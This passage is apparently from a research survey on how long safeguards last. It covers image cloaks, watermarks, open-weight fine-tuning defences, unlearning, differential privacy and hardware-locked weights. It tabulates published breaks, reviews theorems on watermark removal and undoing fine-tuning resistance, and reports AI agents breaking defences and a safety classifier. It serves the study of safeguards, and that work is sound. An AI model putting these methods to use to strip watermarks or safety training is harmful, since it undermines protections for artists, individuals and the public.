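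Six months later, two students, Janssen and Carton (2021), repeated the test on Microsoft's service in *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*. They trained the service on 70 cloaked photos of one of them and on pictures of 40 other people, then gave it 31 uncloaked photos of the same student. It identified all 31 at each of three cloaking strengths. The strongest cloak only lowered the service's average confidence from 96.6% to 79.3%. The students tested one face and ran each test once, but 31 failures out of 31 would be very unlikely if the tool gave 95% protection.

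The table covers this case and others with known dates. Some sources give only a year, so some intervals are ranges or upper limits. Any of the intervals would be shorter if an obscure publication had reported an earlier break.

| Safeguard | Released | Break published | Interval | Tested by | Rough effort | Did the means exist at release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (face cloak) | July 2020 | January 2021 | 6 months | Janssen and Carton | A student project with 101 photos | Yes, in other recognition models |
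| LowKey (face cloak) | January 2021 | June 2021 | 5 months | Radiya-Dixit and colleagues | Retraining a public model | The model came out the same month |
| Fawkes 1.0 (face cloak) | April 2021 | June 2021 | 2 months | Radiya-Dixit and colleagues | Switching to a public model | Yes, a month earlier |
| Glaze 1 (style cloak) | March 2023 | June 2024 | 15 months | Hönig and colleagues | Combining standard image tools | Yes |
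| Mist and Anti-DreamBooth (cloaks) | 2023 | June 2024 | 6 to 17 months | Hönig and colleagues | Combining standard image tools | Yes |
| Nightshade (cloak) | January 2024 | August 2025 | 19 months | Foerster and colleagues | Building and training a new system | Unclear |
| SynthID for images (watermark) | 2023 | April 2026, disputed by Google | Over 2 years | An independent developer | Studying about 200 images | Unclear |
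| RepNoise (open-weight) | 2024 | December 2024 | Under a year | Qi and colleagues | Repeating the developers' tests several times | Yes |
| TAR (open-weight and unlearning) | August 2024 | December 2024 | 4 months | Qi and colleagues | Repeating the developers' tests with small changes | Yes |
| RMU (unlearning) | 2024 | 2024 | Under a year | Deeb and Roger | Retraining on some of the removed facts | Yes |

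Two of these dates are debatable. IMPRESS claimed to defeat Glaze in 2023, which would cut the 15 months to nine at most. Glaze's developers disputed the claim, but Hönig and colleagues later found that the main idea behind IMPRESS was sound. The evidence for the SynthID date is weaker because of Google's denial. Müller and colleagues gave much better evidence that watermarks can fail, but they tested research designs, so their results are weak evidence of how long a watermark lasts in commercial use.

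### What an interval measures

Each interval is the sum of three waits. Let r be the date of release, m the date when a means of defeat became available, d the date when someone first used it successfully, and p the date of publication. Then

p − r = (m − r) + (d − m) + (p − d)

Only the first wait, m − r, describes the safeguard itself. For Fawkes 1.0 it was minus one month, because MagFace came out in March 2021 and the new cloak in April. The other two waits added three months, for the total of two months shown in the table. That total shows only how long it took someone to try MagFace and publish the result. The 15 months for Glaze likewise show only how long it took someone to try an attack and publish it, since the tools that defeated Glaze were available from the start.

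Delays in publication can make a safeguard seem to have lasted much longer than it did. The LightShed researchers deposited their files in January 2025 but did not present the system until August, so they could probably defeat Nightshade at least seven months before the date in the table. A company that finds a way past a cloak has no reason to publish it. In early 2021, the makers of Fawkes reported evidence that Microsoft had trained its service to resist the tool, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*. If they were right, users learned of it only because people outside Microsoft happened to check.

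A published break does not stop people from relying on a tool. Researchers showed in June 2021 that both versions of Fawkes could fail, yet BGR reports that its downloads rose from 500,000 in April 2021 to over 840,000 by May 2022.

Each interval is therefore an upper limit on how long the safeguard withstood the best available attack. Nightshade became breakable no later than 19 months after its release, and possibly was from the first day.

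The intervals also depend on what researchers choose to test. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) covers defences that protect image classifiers against pictures altered to fool them. It explains that academics seldom regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so published attacks tend to cover many at once, in several cases between eight and thirteen. Similarly, one paper tested both LowKey and Fawkes 1.0, so the two cloaking tools have the same break date, and LowKey's interval is longer only because it came out three months earlier.

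People test popular tools first, and a tool that nobody tests can look durable for years. BlurGuard has no row in the table, but that doesn't show it is durable, because the broad outside test by Pleimling and colleagues left it out. Sometimes outsiders want to test a safeguard but can't. Carlini and colleagues found 211 varied papers that proposed a defence and published its code, but they could reproduce only 46 after a few hours' work on each. The rest failed mostly because the software was out of date or badly documented. An average of the intervals in the table would be misleading because it would leave out every safeguard that nobody has tested or managed to break.

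### Comparisons between families

TAR, an open-weight safeguard, lasted four months and Glaze, a style cloak, lasted 15, but these times can't be compared directly because the testers counted different things as a break, from naming a person to forging a watermark. A style cloak fails only by degrees, and Glaze's critics averaged the votes of many viewers. With dangerous knowledge, a single successful attempt may be enough to do harm, so Qi and colleagues gave weight to the worst of several runs.

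Comparisons within a family can be nearly as hard. *MarkSec* (2026) notes that studies of attacks on text watermarks use different models, data, budgets and ways of reporting. Hossain and colleagues found much the same for open-weight safeguards. Of the four designs they looked at, no more than one had been tested by its developers on any of three common safety tests.

Comparisons are sound when the same people test several safeguards under the same conditions. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this for face cloaks, Hossain and colleagues for open-weight models, and several studies for data filtering and unlearning, which they compared with each other.

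In each of the four families, outside testers found that at least one prominent safeguard gave less protection than its developers' tests had suggested. These findings do not establish how often that happens, because failed attacks are harder to publish than successful ones. Outside tests can also be favourable. For example, Xiao and colleagues confirmed that CIR makes unlearning more durable.

### Steps claimed and steps survived

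For open-weight models, researchers also measure durability by how much fine-tuning a safeguard survives. Developers have claimed that their safeguards survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best results in outside tests were several hundred fine-tuning steps. Ordinary safety training and unlearning survive only dozens of steps.

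Hossain and colleagues cite the same comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports. At 64 examples a step, for instance, 10,000 examples amount to only about 156 steps, so a developer's claim of resistance to 10,000 examples would not exceed what outsiders have already confirmed for the best safeguards.

TAR was claimed to withstand 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but Qi and colleagues restored much of the unwanted knowledge with attacks of 1,000 steps.

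Even a confirmed number of steps is a poor guide to how long an attack takes. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A safeguard that survived ten times as many steps might therefore delay an attacker by only an afternoon. Most of the four months between TAR's release and its published break was probably spent designing, checking and writing up the tests rather than running them.

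Developers of other kinds of defence have also made overconfident claims. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported getting past 12 recent defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers for most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

### AI agents as testers

The table has too few rows to show whether attackers are getting faster. Better evidence comes from how well AI agents, which can write and run programs on their own, break published defences.

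AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can break 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 use real research code and 24 are simplified versions written for teaching. An agent breaks a defence if it alters images, within a set limit, so that the classifier's accuracy falls below half its original level. In March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences, while another broke 75% of the teaching versions. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. Even at the highest price, with a 21% success rate, each broken defence would cost about $18.

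By July, Claude Opus 4 could break 30% of the real programs, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, according to the final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). The two models did about equally well on the teaching versions, at 79% and 75%, so the newer one had mainly improved at handling messy code. Several agents together broke 37% of the real programs. These models are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

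The defences that held up in March included all 16 that used an early version of TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning. The agents failed to break these because they kept calling functions that this version did not have. An agent that knew the old library better might have broken some of them.

Results from 2026 suggest that agents can now compete with human specialists on some of these tasks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed attacks, mostly by recombining published ones, that succeeded up to 80% of the time against an OpenAI safety model, compared with 48% for the best existing attack. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reported that agents solved up to 61% of AIRTBench, a set of 70 security challenges involving AI models, and were over 5,000 times more efficient than people on the hard ones. *ProxyEraseAgent* (October 2026) reported a 94.8% success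 rate at removing marks across 11 image watermarking systems.

Only the last of these results concerns one of the four families, and none measures the time from release to break. No comparable figure exists for agents attacking cloaks, open-weight safeguards or unlearning, so it would be wrong to assume agents would do equally well there.

Agents are most likely to shorten the second wait, d − m, between when a means of defeat exists and when someone uses it. A researcher needs the prospect of a publication to justify spending weeks on an obscure tool, but anyone can justify spending a few dollars to have an agent attack it. If agents become good at this work, safeguards will no longer look durable merely because nobody has tested them. Developers can also run agents before release, and might catch failures like that of Fawkes 1.0.

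## Whether any fixed safeguard can be forward-secure

Tests cannot establish that a safeguard is forward-secure, even if AI agents run them. Showing that it will withstand methods nobody has invented yet requires a proof. Cryptographers have spent decades on such proofs and have learned how much the proofs depend on their assumptions.

### What encryption promises

When a browser connects to a bank's website, they agree on a session key, a secret number that encrypts that one conversation. The bank also has a long-term key, which it may use for years. In older systems, the browser chose the session key and sent it in a form that only the long-term key could unlock. A thief who recorded the traffic and stole the long-term key five years later could unlock the session key and read the conversation.

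With forward secrecy, the two computers work out each session key from fresh random numbers, never send it, and delete the numbers and the key when the conversation ends. The bank uses its long-term key only to prove its identity, so a thief who steals that key later still cannot read old conversations.

This protects against stolen keys but not against new methods of calculation. The recording contains enough information to work out the session key, but ordinary computers are too slow to do it. A large quantum computer could work it out for the methods that websites relied on for decades, so an intelligence agency can record traffic now and wait. Websites can switch to methods designed to resist quantum computers, but people whose conversations somebody has already recorded remain exposed, like Fawkes users whose pictures a company scraped in 2020.

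Encryption is still much more likely than an image cloak to withstand later attackers. It relies on the difficulty of a few precisely stated problems that mathematicians have long tried to solve, whereas the Fawkes cloak relied on weaknesses in every recognition model anyone would build. An eavesdropper also gets only scrambled text, while someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a working model.

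The security of the one-time pad, an old cipher, does not depend on any calculation being hard. The cipher combines the message with a random key of the same length, which the sender uses only once. The encrypted text then fits every possible message of that length equally well, so no future computer can determine which one was sent. A safeguard is likewise permanent if the released copy does not contain the protected information, but one that only makes the information hard to extract lasts only as long as its assumptions hold.

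### The theorem against strong watermarks

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without making the content noticeably worse. A weak watermark only has to survive particular changes, such as light editing. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker has two abilities:

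1. The attacker can judge how good an answer to a given prompt is.
2. The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes lead to a good answer that no longer depends on the original.

Write Q(x, y) for the quality of answer y to prompt x. Given a watermarked answer y, such an attacker can efficiently find another answer y′ that very probably has no detectable watermark and satisfies

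Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y)

The attacker does not need the secret key, or even to know which watermark the company uses. A detector with few false alarms has to treat almost all good answers as unmarked, because a person could have written any of them. An attacker who ends up at a random good answer will therefore almost certainly evade detection. If the second assumption holds fully, a better detector cannot help, because the new answer contains no trace of the old one.

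The attacker also does not have to preserve the meaning. A student who wants to cheat, for example, can use a different essay that would get the same grade. The theorem therefore matters less when the attacker has to keep a particular passage or picture.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues tried the idea on three text watermarks in 2023 and removed all three with little loss of quality. They expected better models to make both assumptions easier to meet, since a model that can write a good answer should also be able to recognise one. In a thought experiment, they imagined a request so specific that only one good answer met it. A model that could follow such a request would have no room left to add a watermark.

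*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions and found that neither held well. After 100 to 1,000 rounds of editing, language models could still tell which of two original texts an edited text came from in all 4,555 tests. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% against human judgments. Editing removed the watermark in 26% of attempts on average, and in about 10% once the researchers discounted results that people found worse than the original.

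These averages cover 21 pairings of a watermark with an editing method, and an attacker would choose the best one available. In the most successful pairing, editing removed the watermark in 75% of attempts. About 49% of attempts both removed it and preserved the text's quality, judging by the 20 texts that people reviewed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the theorem's assumptions were unrealistic in 2025 than that text watermarks were safe.

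Progress since then probably favours the attacker. The best judge was a version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better judges could make these attacks work. Only repeating the experiment with current models would show how much difference they make. Judging may also remain hard for some content. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that the first assumption fails for computer programs, because checking whether a program does exactly what the prompt asked can be as hard as well-known unsolvable problems.

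The second assumption raises a different difficulty, because small edits may not lead from one good answer to another without passing through bad ones. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits, with a good story at every stage. Most of the versions in between would be incoherent. A more capable model could avoid them by rewriting the whole text at once. Eventually an attacker may have a model as good as the one that wrote the original, and can ask it for a new answer. The theorem excludes that case by design, because an attacker who can replace the answer doesn't need to remove its watermark.

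### How much editing a watermark can survive

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved a limit that does not depend on anyone's ability to judge quality. It covers watermarks that hide a secret string of symbols in the content. If each symbol has q possible values, no detector can be reliable once an attacker can change more than a share

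1 − 1/q

of the symbols. For a string of zeros and ones, the limit is half. Someone who replaces every bit with the result of a coin toss changes about half of them and leaves a completely random string. A detector that still flagged the string would have to flag unmarked content too. Accepting more false alarms does not solve the problem. Beyond the limit, a detector that flags 20% of unmarked content would catch only about 20% of the altered items.

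The researchers also constructed codes that work for any smaller share of changes, as long as each symbol is changed independently and the key stays secret. Neither computing power nor later inventions affect that result. A mathematical version of the weak watermark can therefore be forward-secure against limited editing.

How useful this is depends on how easily an edit can scramble half of the symbols. An attacker usually has to rewrite much of a text to do that, but images seem more vulnerable. When Francati and colleagues tested a recent image watermark, a routine edit changed about half of the hidden symbols and consistently erased the mark, although the picture still looked intact.

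### The limit on slowing down fine-tuning

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied safeguards meant to make harmful fine-tuning impractically slow. Rosati had earlier led the work on RepNoise. The team first built a strong safeguard of this kind, called SpecDef, and then proved a limit on such safeguards.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in steps to reduce its error. SpecDef makes the error change much more sharply as the weights change, without altering the model's answers. Large steps then overshoot, and steps small enough to avoid overshooting make little progress. At a high enough strength, SpecDef made ordinary fine-tuning fail in the researchers' tests, while the model's scores on general tests barely changed. But it also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people want open weights.

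The researchers then proved that an attacker who understands such a safeguard can undo it. Let M measure how steep the safeguard has made the slopes. By training a model about k times as large, the attacker can reduce M to its kth root:

M → M<sup>1/k</sup>

If M is a million, for instance, doubling the model's size reduces it to a thousand, and tripling the size reduces it to a hundred. A developer who squares M only doubles the size of the model the attacker has to train.

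In an experiment with a small language model, a hundredfold increase in SpecDef's strength enlarged the model the attacker had to train from about four times the protected model's size to about ten times. At the higher strength, training needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory instead of 1.6, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A good gaming computer could handle this easily, but for a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, the same multiples would mean much larger increases in memory and time.

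The theorem covers safeguards that work by slowing training, under standard assumptions about the data and the parts of the network. It does not rule out a safeguard that works another way. It also doesn't cover attackers who have the resources to train a model from scratch or distil the protected one, who can avoid the safeguard anyway.

Data filtering does not depend on slowing training in this sense, so the theorem does not apply to it. But in the same paper, the fastest attack tested overcame one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* in only about 126 steps, compared with an average of about 70 for nine earlier safeguards, including RepNoise and TAR. O'Brien and colleagues, however, had found that their filtered models still lagged after 10,000 steps. The two teams measured recovery differently and may have trained on different text, so the figures are hard to reconcile.

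Rosati and colleagues still think slowing fine-tuning is useful when there is no adversary, for example to keep a company from accidentally removing a model's safety training. They do not think it would stop a state that wanted to use a model to develop weapons.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that the other safeguards lack, but only for individual records. *An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes a private algorithm as a channel from the data to the output. The channel adds random noise, which limits what anyone can learn from the output, whatever method they use.

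Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let A be the training procedure, which includes random noise. A is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less the record can affect the outcome. δ is a tiny allowance for rare cases in which the record affects it more.

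Google trained an open-weight model this way, and *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with δ at about one in nine billion. Since e<sup>2</sup> ≈ 7.4, studying the model can multiply the odds that a particular sequence was in the training data by at most about 7.4. That allows a well-founded suspicion but not certainty. An investigator who started at even odds could become at most 88% sure (7.4/8.4), and one who started at 1% could reach only about 7%. With an ε of 0.1, even odds could rise only to 52.5%.

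Differentially private training limits how far any one sequence can push the weights at each step, then adds random noise to the combined update. The noise has to stay secret, like the random numbers used to generate a session key, because anyone with a record of it could subtract it.

The bound also applies to methods that do not exist yet. Suppose that in 2040 someone invents an analysis g, runs it on the released model and gets a result in some set T. Let S be the set of all models for which g gives a result in T. Then

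Pr[g(A(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e<sup>ε</sup> Pr[g(A(D′)) ∈ T] + δ

The definition covers every set of models, so it covered S before anyone thought of g. Researchers call g post-processing, which includes fine-tuning the model or having a far more capable AI examine its weights. The argument fails only if g uses the original data again. A model trained with differential privacy is therefore forward-secure in the precise sense that no later method can extract more about one record from the weights than the bound allows.

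This protection makes the model much less capable. VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters, correctly answered 11% of the questions on a trivia test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size. Its developers judged it about as useful overall as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. However, they found no sign of memorisation when they gave it the beginnings of about a million training passages, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

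### What the bound leaves out

Differential privacy protects data that goes through the training procedure, but not other copies of that data. A hospital that trains a differentially private model on its records still has the records, and a thief could steal them without using the model. Nor does differential privacy protect a person's address in the training data if it is also on a public website.

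Repetition weakens the guarantee as well. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For seven copies of a sequence, the general bound on the odds is

e<sup>7×2</sup> = e<sup>14</sup> ≈ 1.2 million

The real leakage may be far smaller than this upper limit, but a limit this loose guarantees almost nothing. Long documents have a similar problem because the software splits them into several sequences.

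Differential privacy does not hide what many records have in common. This is a weakness for privacy, but a model has to learn such shared information to be useful. VaultGemma's developers wanted it to learn general knowledge without depending much on any one document. Differential privacy therefore cannot keep a model from learning dangerous biology that appears in hundreds of papers, though it could protect a secret that appears in only one short passage. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) defines a guarantee for such secrets, under which an attacker cannot reliably tell whether the training text contained the secret or a blank in its place.

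### Certified unlearning

A similar bound can apply to deletion. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) compares U, the model after a record has gone, with R, a model that never had the record. Removal is certified if, for every set T of possible models,

e<sup>−ε</sup> ≤ Pr[U ∈ T] / Pr[R ∈ T] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>

The post-processing argument applies here too. If the bound holds, relearning can recover little more about the deleted record than it could from a model never trained on it. RMU and the other approximate methods lack this assurance, because they could only be tested to see whether the knowledge returned.

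A model trained with differential privacy already meets this definition, because its weights depend so little on any one record that the developer can leave them unchanged when a record is deleted. But the developer has to plan for this from the start. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out that a deployed language model trained without differential privacy cannot acquire the guarantee afterwards.

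Proofs for deep networks are also hard to obtain. *WARP* (2025) explains that certified methods based on differential privacy need a starting model trained with the same noisy procedure. When it applied one of these methods to deep image classifiers, none of the formal conditions held, so the calculated ε described the amount of noise but was not a guarantee. By contrast, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) notes that certificates based on comparing weights can overstate the actual privacy risk.

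Deletion requests tend to keep coming. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) tailors the noise to a particular request, but its guarantee does not directly cover a series of requests. A certificate for a new version of a model also does not protect the deleted record in published copies of the old version.

### Where this leaves each kind of safeguard

No guarantee of this kind is possible for a cloaked photograph, because friends must still be able to recognise the face in it. The cloak can last only if machines never learn to recognise the face as those friends do. The same applies to cloaks that protect an artist's style.

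Watermarks do better because some can provably survive a limited amount of editing. But they cannot be expected to survive an attacker who can make larger changes without spoiling the content, and better models let more people do this.

The theorem by Rosati and colleagues counts against open-weight safeguards that rely on fine-tuning being slow, and no comparable proof supports the others. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes mathematically verifiable limits on AI models as promising, but nobody has yet demonstrated them on the largest models.

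Unlearning can be forward-secure for a person's record if the developer trains the model with enough noise and releases only the version without that record. For a dangerous capability, there is no agreed definition of successful unlearning on which to base a proof.

Data filtering gives a perfect guarantee about the documents it removes, with ε and δ both zero, because a document that never reaches training cannot affect the weights. But the guarantee does not cover a document's subject, which a model may still learn from texts that the filter missed or that an attacker supplies later. Casper and colleagues also list as an open question whether models can work out dangerous knowledge from innocuous text that a filter lets through.

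### Encrypted and hardware-bound weights

Some researchers propose preventing users from reading the weights. A developer could encrypt them before release, but the user's computer has to decrypt them to run the model. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) points out that the key must then be on the same device, where a determined owner may find it.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers, could avoid this. In the version that Casper and colleagues describe, the developer publishes an encrypted model, and only the developer can encrypt questions for it. Users have to send each question to the developer first, who can refuse it. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but gpt-oss-120b has over a thousand times as many. If somebody broke the encryption later, everyone who had downloaded the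 model could decrypt it, just as a quantum computer could decrypt recorded messages.

A developer can also publish part of a model and run the rest on its own servers. The user's computer must then exchange data with the server for every token, which slows the model down. Casper and colleagues add that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and that nobody knows how large the hidden part of a leading model would have to be. Other schemes try to release weights in a protected form that people can still run. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, found that one prominent scheme did not meet its security goals.

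Other proposals rely on hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three degrees of protection. In the weakest, a sealed area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, decrypts the weights and keeps them hidden from the computer's owner. In the second, the model works properly only on one chip, which the software identifies by tiny physical differences from manufacturing. In the third, the manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the chip.

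*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that developers can protect weights with sealed processors on current hardware. But it acknowledges that most such systems still use general-purpose processors, which run large models much more slowly than the usual graphics chips. Clifford and Saravanan (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, had a smaller goal. They tied models to particular hardware with little overhead, to make using a stolen copy elsewhere inconvenient rather than impossible.

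Stronger hardware protection is still mostly a plan. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a tamper-proof module for storing weights as the eighth most important security priority. Such a module would have to withstand an owner who can open the case and try new tools on it for years.

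As Casper and colleagues acknowledge, a model locked in this way is also no longer open-weight in the usual sense, because users cannot run it independently. Researchers could not freely inspect or adapt it, and smaller developers might not be able to afford the hardware. Casper's group sees these methods mainly as steps before a full release, during which a developer can watch how people use the model, and the protection ends once the developer publishes the ordinary weights.

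Building the weights into a chip would stop the owner from fine-tuning them, but would not make the model's answers safe. If a user found a prompt that got past the model's refusals, the manufacturer could not fix the chips it had already sold. The owner could also train an ordinary model on the chip's answers and then fine-tune that model.
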